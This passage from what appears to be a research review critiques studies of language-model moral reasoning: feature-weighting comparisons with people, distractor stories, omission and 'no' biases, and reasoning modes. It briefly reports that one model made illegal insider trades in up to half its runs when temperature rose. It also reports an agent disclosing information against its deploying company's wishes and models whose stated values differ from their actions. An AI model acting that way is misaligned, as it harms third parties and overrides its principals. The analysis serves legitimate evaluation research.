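Kilov and colleagues tried to assess the reasoning more directly by having people judge separate parts of each answer. They tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each case, a model or person listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and explained why each mattered. The model or person then recommended an action and identified what further information would help.

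The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. In one, Emma, a reviewer with a large following, receives a product from a technology company and finds it poor and possibly harmful to users. She must decide whether to criticise it publicly or protect her relationship with the company. The case description includes little beyond the main considerations on both sides.

The second used 12 new cases. In one of these, Ethan, a volunteer for a cat rescue, visits a home to see whether it would suit a cat. The story includes recent rain, a passing train, barking dogs and cluttered floors, along with three thin children in clothes with holes, who try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable and describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what he should do now. The word "neglect" never appears in the story, so the reader has to notice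 that the children may need help.

In each experiment, 22 people recruited online answered three cases apiece, and the researchers picked the best answer to each case. For the new cases, they also recruited 12 professional philosophers and again picked the best answers. Nearly 600 other members of the public then compared pairs of answers on all five dimensions.

The researchers analysed these choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every source a score, β, based on how often its answers win. Here the lay respondents' answers have a score of 0, so a model's chance of beating them is

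1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β)).

The table shows the scores that differed significantly from 0, with the chance of winning in brackets. A score of 0.33 gives a 58% chance of winning, and −0.35 gives 41%.

| Model | Finding features, published cases | Finding features, new cases | Weighing features, published cases | Weighing features, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – | 0.28 (57%) | – |
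| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – | 0.25 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) | 0.18 (54%) | −0.34 (42%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) | – | −0.17 (46%) |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the lay respondents on any dimension. GPT-4o was better at giving reasons (0.18) and Llama 3.3 at reaching a clear conclusion (0.20). Four models were better at identifying what further information would help, with scores from 0.16 to 0.22. On the new cases, no model differed significantly from the lay respondents in its reasons or conclusions, but Gemini was still better at identifying useful further information.

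Most of these effects are small. Even Claude's answers to the new cases, which did worst in the table, would win about two comparisons in five. The assessors often disagreed with each other. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority on the published cases and 73% on the new ones, but eight people choosing at random would average 64%, because one side usually gets more votes by chance.

The statistical significance of the smaller effects is also doubtful. If each of the 590 assessors in the first experiment made five comparisons, as the procedure describes, the standard error of a score should be about 0.09. But Claude's score of 0.14 for finding features has a reported p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 0.065 and would require roughly twice as many comparisons. With the larger error, the leads of GPT-4o and o1 in finding features would still be significant, as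 would Claude's and Gemini's deficits on the new cases, but DeepSeek's two results would not. More assessors also can't make up for the small number of cases, since each source contributed only 12 answers per experiment.

### Why the models lost their lead

Kilov and colleagues attribute the models' earlier lead to the prepackaging that they criticise in other tests. The writer of a prepackaged case keeps the details that matter, leaves out irrelevant ones, and uses words such as "steal" or "lie" that identify the moral issue. Readers also normally assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. That assumption works well in Emma's case, but in Ethan's it would make the train seem as important as the children.

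This explanation fits the results for the separate dimensions. The models fell behind in finding features and weighing them, but not in giving reasons. Assessors judged the reasons based on the features an answer had listed, so a model could argue well for the importance of a minor detail. Poor selection could also explain the poor weighing, because a model that lists the cluttered floor as one of Ethan's five considerations has to give the floor some of its 100 points.

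The models may have learned good answers to the published cases, such as Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, from their training data.

The human answers also changed between the experiments, and the effect of this is harder to rule out. Different people wrote them, and most assessors now lived in Britain, whereas most of the earlier ones lived in North America. β measures performance only relative to the lay answers, so better lay answers would lower every model's score. A uniform drop of about 0.3 in the scores for finding features would roughly reproduce the results for four of the six models. Claude's score fell by more than that, and Llama's by less.

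A weakness shared by the models would produce much the same result as an effect of irrelevant detail. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same people and models the same case with and without the irrelevant details, as some other experiments on models do. Until then, the second experiment is good evidence that models can lose their advantage on unfamiliar, untidy cases, but weaker evidence that irrelevant detail is the cause.

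The new cases were still easier in one respect than many real situations, because the instructions told the models that they would read a story and answer questions about its moral aspects. An agent drawing up a rota has to notice any moral issues without being told to look for them.

### Who counts as an expert?

The philosophers did no better than the lay respondents on any dimension. Their highest reported score, 0.10 for reaching clear conclusions, was not significantly different from 0.

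The way the researchers selected answers could explain part of this. For each case, they chose the best of about five lay answers but the best of only three from philosophers. If quality is normally distributed within each group, the best of five answers is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the group's mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. Selection therefore raised the quality of the lay answers more. It didn't raise the quality of the models' answers, because the researchers used each model's first answer. So a model that ties with the "humans" in this study has matched the best of several people's answers.

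The assessors may also have been unable to recognise what philosophers do well. Libert and colleagues describe the study as scoring models against an ethicist baseline, but the reference answers came from lay people, and the judges were also lay people. Such judges may have given philosophers no credit for careful distinctions that seemed fussy to them.

Philosophers may be no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, but this is difficult to test. We can identify chess masters by the games they win and check forecasts against the weather, but there is no comparable outcome that everyone would accept as showing that an ethicist's advice was right.

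*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* uses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist, to illustrate the problem of disagreement between experts. For cases such as a patient who refuses treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response served or violated four duties, including respect for autonomy, and said which response was right. The program then looked for a rule that reproduced her judgements. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and frameworks.

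*Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise is possible. A modest version of that assumption seems reasonable. Philosophers practise finding hidden premises, testing principles against counterexamples and noticing when a conclusion doesn't follow. They could be expert at this without being more likely than a sensible nurse or grandparent to give the right advice, which is another reason to have experts grade an answer's reasoning instead of its verdict.

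The studies that use Appiah are also limited because he is only one person. He writes for newspaper readers, who want a column to be enjoyable as well as sound. If a model outscores him, readers like its advice at least as much as one columnist's. That is impressive, but it is only weak evidence of how the model compares with moral philosophers in general.

### What this says about general ability

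None of these studies compares moral ratings with general benchmark performance, so even if a model clearly outperformed experts, we wouldn't know where its skill came from. Better general reasoning could produce it, but so could training on thousands of advice columns. Developers also train chat models to give answers that human raters like, and studies of readers' preferences measure almost the same thing. Readers could therefore rate a model as highly as Appiah because it was trained to be pleasant to talk to, even if it hadn't improved in mathematics or science.

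The study by Kilov and colleagues offers weak evidence that general ability may not predict moral reasoning. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length, and it is much better than GPT-4o at mathematics, but it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o at finding and weighing features in the published cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also among the stronger of the six models on general tests, did worst on the new cases. With only six models, however, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may not share this weakness.

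The fall on the new cases may reflect a general weakness in selecting information rather than a specifically moral one. A model that can't tell which details matter in Ethan's story might have the same trouble with a long fault report or a physics problem full of unnecessary measurements.

Researchers could check this with the same stories. They might ask a model which details of Ethan's visit matter for deciding whether the home would suit a cat, and separately which matter for deciding what he should do about the children. If the model does badly on both questions, it probably has a general problem with picking out relevant details. If it picks out the dogs and the clutter for the first question but misses the children's thinness for the second, the case for a specifically moral weakness is much stronger.

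## Experiments that change the wording, the context or the role

Many researchers now keep everything that matters morally in a case the same, change something that shouldn't matter, and check whether the model's judgement changes. In the simplest version, the model gets the same case with and without irrelevant details. If its judgement changes, something other than the moral facts influenced at least one of the answers. Nobody has to decide which answer is right, so the design avoids most of the arguments about who should grade moral reasoning.

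The researchers have to be right that the change is irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes several ways to alter a dilemma about breaking a rule. One adds a vivid description of the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve. If this makes a model more likely to favor breaking the rule, the model may be responding sensibly, because the description also shows how bad the suffering is.

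Changing the labels on the answers is a safer test. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

### A preference for "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people and found omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, and a bias toward answering "no".

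These are easy to confuse because most dilemmas ask whether to act, so answering "no" also means doing nothing. Researchers can separate them by asking both whether to act and whether to refrain from acting. Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague has falsified a record, and a model answers her as follows (the figures are invented).

| Question | Model answers "no" | Model favours reporting |
|---|---|---|
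| Should I report her? | 80% | 20% |
| Should I keep quiet about it? | 60% | 60% |

The model favours reporting 40% of the time on average across the two questions, which is a mild preference for inaction. The 40-point gap between the questions comes from its preference for answering "no". A model with only omission bias would favour reporting equally often on both questions.

Cheung and colleagues ran four studies:

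| Study | Human participants | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, representative of the US | 22 dilemmas | Models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, but were more altruistic in collective action problems |
| 2 | 474 | Moral dilemmas | The same omission bias; most models also preferred "no", but people did not |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit | Both biases appeared again in the models |
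| 4 | – | Models with and without fine-tuning | Both biases probably come from fine-tuning |

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the people in the third study showed neither bias.

Omission bias may be defensible. Many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and an adviser who can't check the facts has some reason to prefer the option that is easier to reverse, which is often to wait. But no moral theory makes the nurse's duty depend on whether she asks if she should speak up or if she should keep quiet, so the preference for "no" is stronger evidence of bad reasoning than omission bias is.

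It is also apparently avoidable, since an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception. If fine-tuning is the cause, developers changed their models' moral advice unintentionally.

### A foul smell before the dilemma

Some psychologists hold that people's moral behaviour depends heavily on trivial features of a situation. In experiments, people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond similarly.

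The experiment used 30 short stories and 30 images, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The experiment left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties.

In the main experiment, a story came first, then the word "Later" and a dilemma from MoralChoice. That test has 687 clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 hard ones. Shaw and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to each answer and calculated

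p(follows the moral rule) ÷ (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks it)).

If a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to helping the victim and 0.18 to ignoring them, with the remaining 0.10 on other text, the probability of helping, counting only those two options, is 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.8.

On the clear cases, unpleasant stories lowered this figure by more than 30 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, compared with no story. Compared with neutral stories, the largest fall for any model was only a little over 10 points. Every kind of story made Llama 3.2 3B less likely to follow the rules, so about 20 of its 30 points must have come from adding text of any kind. Zhu and Lazar cite the larger fall when they summarise this study among the sceptical findings they dispute, but the smaller one is the better estimate of the effect of unpleasantness.

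Shaw and colleagues also asked models to judge other people's behaviour. Qwen3 4B was over 15 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones. The effects were smaller and less regular on longer posts from Reddit. Gemma 3 4B became 4.5 points more likely to decide that everyone involved had behaved badly.

The MoralChoice results may exaggerate the problem. The models had to answer immediately with a letter, so they could not first write that the smell was irrelevant. The stories and the dilemmas also address the reader as "you", so a model might have interpreted the question as being about what a person in a bad mood would do. That explanation works less well for the models' judgements about other people, which also shifted.

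Three of the four models were small, with three or four billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the only strong one, followed the rules on MoralChoice least often after unpleasant stories, but its judgements of other people did not shift significantly.

### Hundreds of grim stories

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, interfered much more heavily by having models read stories about wrongdoing before answering Moral Scenarios, the part of MMLU that asks about two short stories at once. They wrote or adapted 300 negative stories, 100 about homicide and the rest about everyday wrongs such as deception and breaches of privacy.

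After the homicide stories, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 49% and Mistral 7B's from 53% to 39%. Yu and colleagues report average falls of 12% to 31%, although some models barely changed and a few improved slightly in some conditions.

The experiment compared grim stories with no stories, so part of the fall may come from the length of the text. The paired format also makes small changes look larger. If mistakes on the two stories in a pair are independent, 60% on pairs corresponds to √0.60 = 77% on single stories, and 49% corresponds to 70%. A seven-point fall in judging single stories would be enough to produce the result, as would some trouble matching answers to letters after a long text.

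Two further results suggest that the content of the stories also matters. Stories about the neglect of vulnerable people lowered scores on questions about vulnerable people more than homicide stories did. First-person stories also lowered scores more than third-person versions with the same meaning. Both comparisons were between sets of grim stories, so the presence of grim text alone can't explain the differences.

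Yu and colleagues also found that the models erred in different directions. GPT models and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more tolerant of mild wrongdoing, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B began to condemn harmless behaviour.

The paper describes moderately aligned models as the most vulnerable, but it defines alignment as accuracy on the same test without the stories. A model that starts near the guessing rate of 25% can't fall much further, so we would expect larger falls in the middle group than in the bottom one whatever the models' alignment. The results also include Qwen models that are missing from the paper's list of the ten it tested, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing the groups.

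### Do values, reasons and choices agree?

Other researchers test whether a model's answers to related questions contradict each other. MINT Lab describes an early example from 2024, in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires, one on how much abstract values such as loyalty matter and one on how wrong particular acts are. Someone who rates loyalty highly should judge a disloyal act more harshly.

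People were only moderately consistent between their abstract and concrete answers, and the models were much less so. The abstract answers accounted for 17 to 38% of the variation in the concrete ones among people (correlations of 0.41 to 0.62), and 1 to 10% among the models (correlations of 0.10 to 0.32).

A model can have a low R² without being hypocritical. People in a group differ in how much they care about values such as loyalty, and this variation makes prediction possible. If the data for a model are repeated answers from that one model, its values may hardly vary, and R² could be near zero even if it applied them faithfully. Both models date from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

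In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give the same reasons before and after a decision. They used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, varying the groups' size, age, sex, fitness and social status. A second model classified each reason as consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) or deontological (about duties and principles, such as treating people equally).

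| Average across models | Reasons first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of reasons (−1 = all deontological, +1 = all consequentialist) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Saved the larger group | 79% | 64% |

Samway and colleagues write in their abstract that models favour deontological reasons when they reason before deciding, but the average of 0.05 is very close to an even balance. The shift towards outcomes when models give reasons after deciding is clearer. These later reasons predicted the models' choices less well than the earlier ones, so Samway and colleagues think the later reasons may justify choices that the models made in some other way.

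The order changed the choices too, by 15 percentage points. Asking a model to work through a problem before it answers also changes its answers in mathematics, so this effect isn't evidence of a weakness specific to moral reasoning.

Across all the dilemmas, MMLU scores had no significant correlation with the balance between consequentialist and deontological reasons (−0.23). But when the groups differed in size, more capable models used more consequentialist reasons (0.43), and when the groups were equal, they used more deontological ones (−0.63). Both trends are sensible, since the number of lives at stake can't decide between equal groups. The two trends largely cancel out in the overall figure, so it doesn't show that the models' reasons were related to general ability.

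Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, they argue that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had a language model assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages. It placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, which typically account for about 20% of people. Larger models scored higher, but scale explained only 5% of the variation.

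They concede that the test may be circular, because developers train models to talk about rights and dignity, and answers that do so score at the highest stages. They also didn't check the classifications against human ones. The high scores therefore mainly show that Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to compare current models.

More interestingly, Kasat and colleagues claim that some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage choices. The mismatch was largest in models such as GPT-oss-120b and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. But Kohlberg scored people's explanations, and a person at any stage might say that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't, so it is hard to see how a choice alone could have a stage. It would be better to test for direct contradictions, such as an answer in which the model puts life above property and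 then advises Heinz to respect the chemist's property.

### The model as an agent

In the experiments described so far, models gave a judgement or made a hypothetical choice. Libert and colleagues instead gave models a role and recorded whether they took a particular action. Besides the smart-home company, they used scenarios involving a chemical leak and a financial service. In the first, an agent must decide whether to intervene before the legal review is finished. In the second, a customer asks about data policies, and the company would prefer that its agent only link to them.

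The experiment combined five paraphrases of each scenario with five levels of stakes, and each combination was run 100 times. In the smart-home case, the price of the upgrade rises from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension. If a model's true rate were 50% for all five paraphrases, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest. In their worst cases, eight of the nine models showed gaps of more than 50 points.

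Four properties make up a model's score in each scenario:

- Stability (S) is high if paraphrasing makes little difference to how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity (M) is high if rising stakes push the model in one direction, without reversals.
- Decisiveness (D) is high if the model nearly always acts or nearly always doesn't, and low if it acts about half the time.
- Pareto viability (P) uses extra versions in which everyone involved prefers the same option and the authorities permit it. If the model picks that option in a fraction c of runs, P = 2c − 1.

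The overall score is (S × M × D × P)^¼, with a negative P counted as zero. A model that always acts gets full marks for the first three properties. But it is right in only half of the extra versions, so P and the overall score are both 0.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall score of any model in the financial scenario, 0.81, even though it chose the agreed option only 72% of the time (P = 0.43). It almost always told the customer about the policy, which gave it a decisiveness of 1. It often did so even after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

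| Model | Chemical leak | Financial service | Smart home | Average | Largest gap between paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
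| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

Low decisiveness is the weakest evidence of failure. Libert and colleagues designed the main dilemmas so that both options were defensible, and a person who finds two options equally good might reasonably choose either. Instability is harder to excuse, because a paraphrase gives the agent no reason to change its mind.

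The models did respond to the stakes. As the price of the smart-home upgrade rose, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it fell from 96% to 2%. Averaged over paraphrases, its conduct looks humane and orderly. But a company that deploys it will probably use only one wording of the instructions, so it can't assume its own agent will match the average.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, can also affect its decisions. In a separate scenario about insider trading, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades from 5% to 53%. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet refused to trade at every temperature.

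These results are about an agent's disposition, which depends on the model, its instructions and its settings together. A developer can change that disposition without giving the model any new ability to reason about ethics. DeepSeek V3.1 had the same training whether it traded illegally in 5% of its runs or in half of them.

### Do good test scores predict good conduct?

The study of 26 chat models described earlier allows a rough answer. Scores on ETHICS had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability, and scores for good conduct in the MACHIAVELLI games had one of −0.50. When two measures have correlations a and b with a third, the correlation between them has to lie in the range

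a × b ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²)).

The estimate here is −0.41 ± 0.50, or between −0.91 and 0.09. In that sample, models with more moral knowledge behaved at most slightly better in the games, and may have behaved much worse. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested are old and their conduct scores differed little. Shaw and colleagues also cite several studies from 2025 which found that the values models state differ from those their actions express.

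Among newer models, only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have published scores both in the agent scenarios of Libert and colleagues and in Zhu and Lazar's retest of *MoReBench*, and two models are too few to establish a correlation. Gemini had the higher average in the agent scenarios and the higher score for open-ended answers to the dilemmas, but GPT-5.4 did better at writing rubrics.

A better study would use the same case twice. In one version, a model analyzes whether the company's agent should recommend the upgrade to the confused customer. In the other, the model is the agent. If the model condemns the sale in its analysis but makes it as the agent, it could reason about the case but wasn't disposed to act on that reasoning. If it favors the sale in both versions, the reasoning itself may be at fault. Researchers would have to repeat both versions with several paraphrases, because the wording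 might otherwise explain a difference between analysis and action.

### Would the same thing happen outside ethics?

An irrelevant sentence can also make a model fail a mathematics problem. Shaw and colleagues cite research showing that models attend to irrelevant details and prefer options because of their position. Libert and colleagues cite work in which superficial changes to a prompt altered scores on ordinary capability tests. So when a model's moral judgement changes with the prompt, the cause may be a general sensitivity to prompts rather than anything specific to moral reasoning.

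A matched control would settle this by applying the same irrelevant change to a moral and a non-moral question. The questions should be alike in length, format and difficulty. Here is a pair that could follow the story about a foul smell:

- "Later, you notice that a customer has left £40 on the counter. Do you (A) run after her or (B) keep the money?"
- "Later, you have to send a parcel that must arrive tomorrow. Do you (A) use the next-day service or (B) use the five-day service?"

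Suppose a model chooses A this often:

| Story before the question | Lost money | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Neutral | 90% | 90% |
| Foul smell | 75% | 88% |

Adding any story lowers the model's score by five points on both questions, which is a general effect of extra text. An unpleasant smell in the story lowers the score by a further 15 points on the moral question but only two on the parcel question. The 13-point difference looks specific to morality. If the parcel score had also fallen to 75%, the model would be easily distracted, but there would be no reason to call the weakness moral.

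The moral and non-moral questions have to be equally difficult because the probability of an uncertain answer is easier to change. Suppose an irrelevant story reduces the log-odds of an answer, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by 1. An answer with a probability of 50% falls to 27%, while one with a probability of 95% falls only to 87%. A comparison between hard dilemmas and easy sums would therefore make moral reasoning look fragile even if the story reduced the log-odds equally in both.

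For hard dilemmas, researchers would need a second control, a non-moral choice that also requires weighing, such as one between a quiet flat far from work and a noisy one nearby. If the foul smell moved that choice as much as it moved the dilemma, the problem would be with unsettled choices in general. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests of 30 cognitive biases in general decisions and ran them on 20 models, so suitable non-moral questions may not be hard to find.

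Most of the studies in this section lack a control with non-moral questions. Shaw and colleagues applied their stories to three collections of moral questions, and Yu and colleagues measured accuracy only on Moral Scenarios. Samway and colleagues, Kasat and colleagues, and Libert and colleagues all used dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues made a different, valuable comparison with human participants and found that people don't share the models' preference for "no", but the same models might also say "no" when someone asks whether to take the motorway.

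*A moral Turing test* compares the responses of two versions of GPT-3.5 to non-moral scenarios and two kinds of moral dilemma. This comparison doesn't show whether the same irrelevant change would affect moral and non-moral scenarios equally.

Comparing stronger and weaker models gives some indirect evidence. If these failures come from general weaknesses rather than a specifically moral one, they should shrink as models improve overall, and in the question-and-answer experiments they often do. GPT-4.1 judged other people more consistently than the three small models did, and large reasoning models had the smallest mismatches between reasons and choices. MINT Lab also reports a 2025 study of Reddit dilemmas in which GPT-4 agreed with its own earlier verdicts more than Llama 2 did (0.85 against 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement).

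The agent scenarios show no such trend. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, below Llama 3.3, a much older and weaker model. But the average is a poor way to rank models, because the scenarios don't seem to measure one thing. Across the nine models, the correlations between pairs of scenarios are −0.58, −0.34 and 0.38, none statistically significant. An average of scores this inconsistent is unlikely to correlate strongly with general ability, or with anything else, without many more scenarios.

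## Evidence from training and from inside the models

GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 differ in size, age, training text and much else, and any of these could account for a difference in their moral reasoning scores. Comparing them therefore can't show how either model's moral reasoning would change if its general ability changed. In an intervention, a researcher copies a model, changes one thing in the copy, and gives both versions the same tests, so only that change or chance can explain a difference in their results.

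### Double dissociation

The strongest evidence that moral reasoning is separate from general ability would be a double dissociation, an idea from the study of brain injuries. It would require one change to a model that harms moral reasoning but not general ability, and another that does the reverse.

Suppose a model starts with a general score of 80 and a moral score of 60. Researchers make change A to one copy and change B to another. The scores below are invented.

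| After change A | After change B | What the pattern would support |
|---|---|---|
| General 80, moral 40 | General 60, moral 60 | The two abilities depend at least partly on different things |
| General 80, moral 40 | General 60, moral 30 | Moral reasoning may need something extra, or may just be easier to damage |
| General 60, moral 45 | General 70, moral 52 | The two abilities depend largely on the same things |

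The second pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. If someone with flu can walk but not run, that only shows that running is more demanding. A patient who could run but not walk would be much harder to explain.

Even the first pattern could be misleading if the tests have different formats. Suppose change A teaches the model to answer everything in one sentence. Its score would fall sharply on a moral test with long rubrics, but not on a multiple-choice science test. Change B might make the model stop stating which option it has chosen, which would sharply lower its science score but barely affect its moral essays. The scores would show a double dissociation even though neither change had affected the model's reasoning.

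### Turning reasoning on

The simplest intervention, which requires no training, is to ask a model the same question with reasoning turned on and off. Many current models have a setting that makes them reason before they answer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared the two modes in five models on 100 scenarios, sampling each answer three times and taking the majority verdict.

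| Model | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Named moral theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed the theory a model cited for its verdict more often than it changed the verdict itself. Some of the changed verdicts were probably noise, since the three samples disagreed on up to seven scenarios even within the same setting. The settings also aren't equivalent. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning are about two sentences, so its result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

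A changed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and Madur's scenarios have no official answers. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with reasoning. But he selected those scenarios for their disagreement, and some of it would probably have disappeared in any second round of answers. Overall agreement hardly changed (0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, where 1 is perfect). If the other 79 scenarios had stayed unanimous, overall agreement would have risen to about 0.84, so reasoning must also have created some new disagreements.

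*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025) compares fast, intuitive answers with explicit reasoning on taboos, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI. Models that didn't reason agreed more closely with human intuitions, while those that did tended to favour choices based on consequences or rules, sometimes overriding autonomy and privacy. The study treats this as a shift away from human values. That may be so, but people's first reactions to taboos aren't always right, so a model that departs from them may be reasoning well or badly.

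Even the direction of the change is uncertain. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) re-examines a claim that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian. On the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people, the reasoning models always favoured diverting it, but so did GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers. GPT-4o wavered or refused with the original wording, and favoured diverting the trolley almost every time with two other wordings. Reasoning seems to have made the answers more decisive and less dependent on wording, but not more utilitarian.

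Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning improves moral judgement by giving six OpenAI models 100 questions with accepted answers. Asking for four steps of moral reasoning raised average accuracy from 53.8% to 60.8%. When the models also had to follow a single moral theory, the four steps made almost no difference (54.0% without them, 53.4% with them).

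That is modest evidence that organised reasoning helps if the model can draw on several kinds of consideration. It doesn't show that moral reasoning is a separate capability, because there were no matched non-moral questions for comparison.

### Training on mathematics and code

Training on problems with checkable answers might teach habits that also help with moral questions, a possibility raised in an earlier section. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an experiment close to the one needed to test this. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning). Another tried the problems itself and received a reward for correct answers (reinforcement learning).

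| Version of the model | Mathematics | Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | Other tasks (conversation, instructions, common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitated solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Each figure is an average over four benchmarks. The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

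Both copies became much better at mathematics, but imitation more than halved the average score on the other tasks, while reinforcement learning raised it. The effect of mathematics training on moral reasoning may therefore also depend on the training method, but the experiment didn't measure that effect, because none of the 12 benchmarks tests moral reasoning.

The experiment also shows that training can easily improve one ability while weakening another. The copy trained to imitate solutions gained 22 points in mathematics but lost more than eight on a test of answering questions in conversation, where it had started at only 10. That loss doesn't show that conversation needs a separate reasoning mechanism. If training on mathematics lowered a model's moral scores in the same way, moral reasoning would be separate from mathematics in a practical sense, but perhaps no more so than many ordinary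 language tasks.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compares a base model with two fine-tuned versions on MORU, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty. On MORU's 67 English questions, the base model scored 58.0%, the version trained on general helpfulness scored 46.4%, and the version trained on code scored about 72%.

We would expect the opposite if technical training crowded out moral reasoning. With so few questions, the 12-point fall could be due to chance, though the 25-point gap between the two fine-tuned versions is harder to attribute to chance. The two training sets may also have taught different styles of answer, one of which suited the scoring better. If the version fine-tuned for helpfulness kept its scores in mathematics and science, the result would be half of a double dissociation.

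Kasat and colleagues found no significant effect of training type on the Kohlberg stage of models' answers (p = 0.065). But they compared different models rather than versions of one model, so other differences between the models could have hidden an effect.

### Training on moral material

Researchers have also tried to train moral reasoning directly. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) took the hard dilemmas from MoralChoice and had Claude Sonnet 4 work out which option a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude concluded that the utilitarian would kill him and the other two would refuse.

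An and Du then trained three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, each on one theory. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the theory's option and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. They trained the copies on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed and tested them on 50 others.

| Theory used in training | Alignment with that theory before training | Best alignment during training |
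|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
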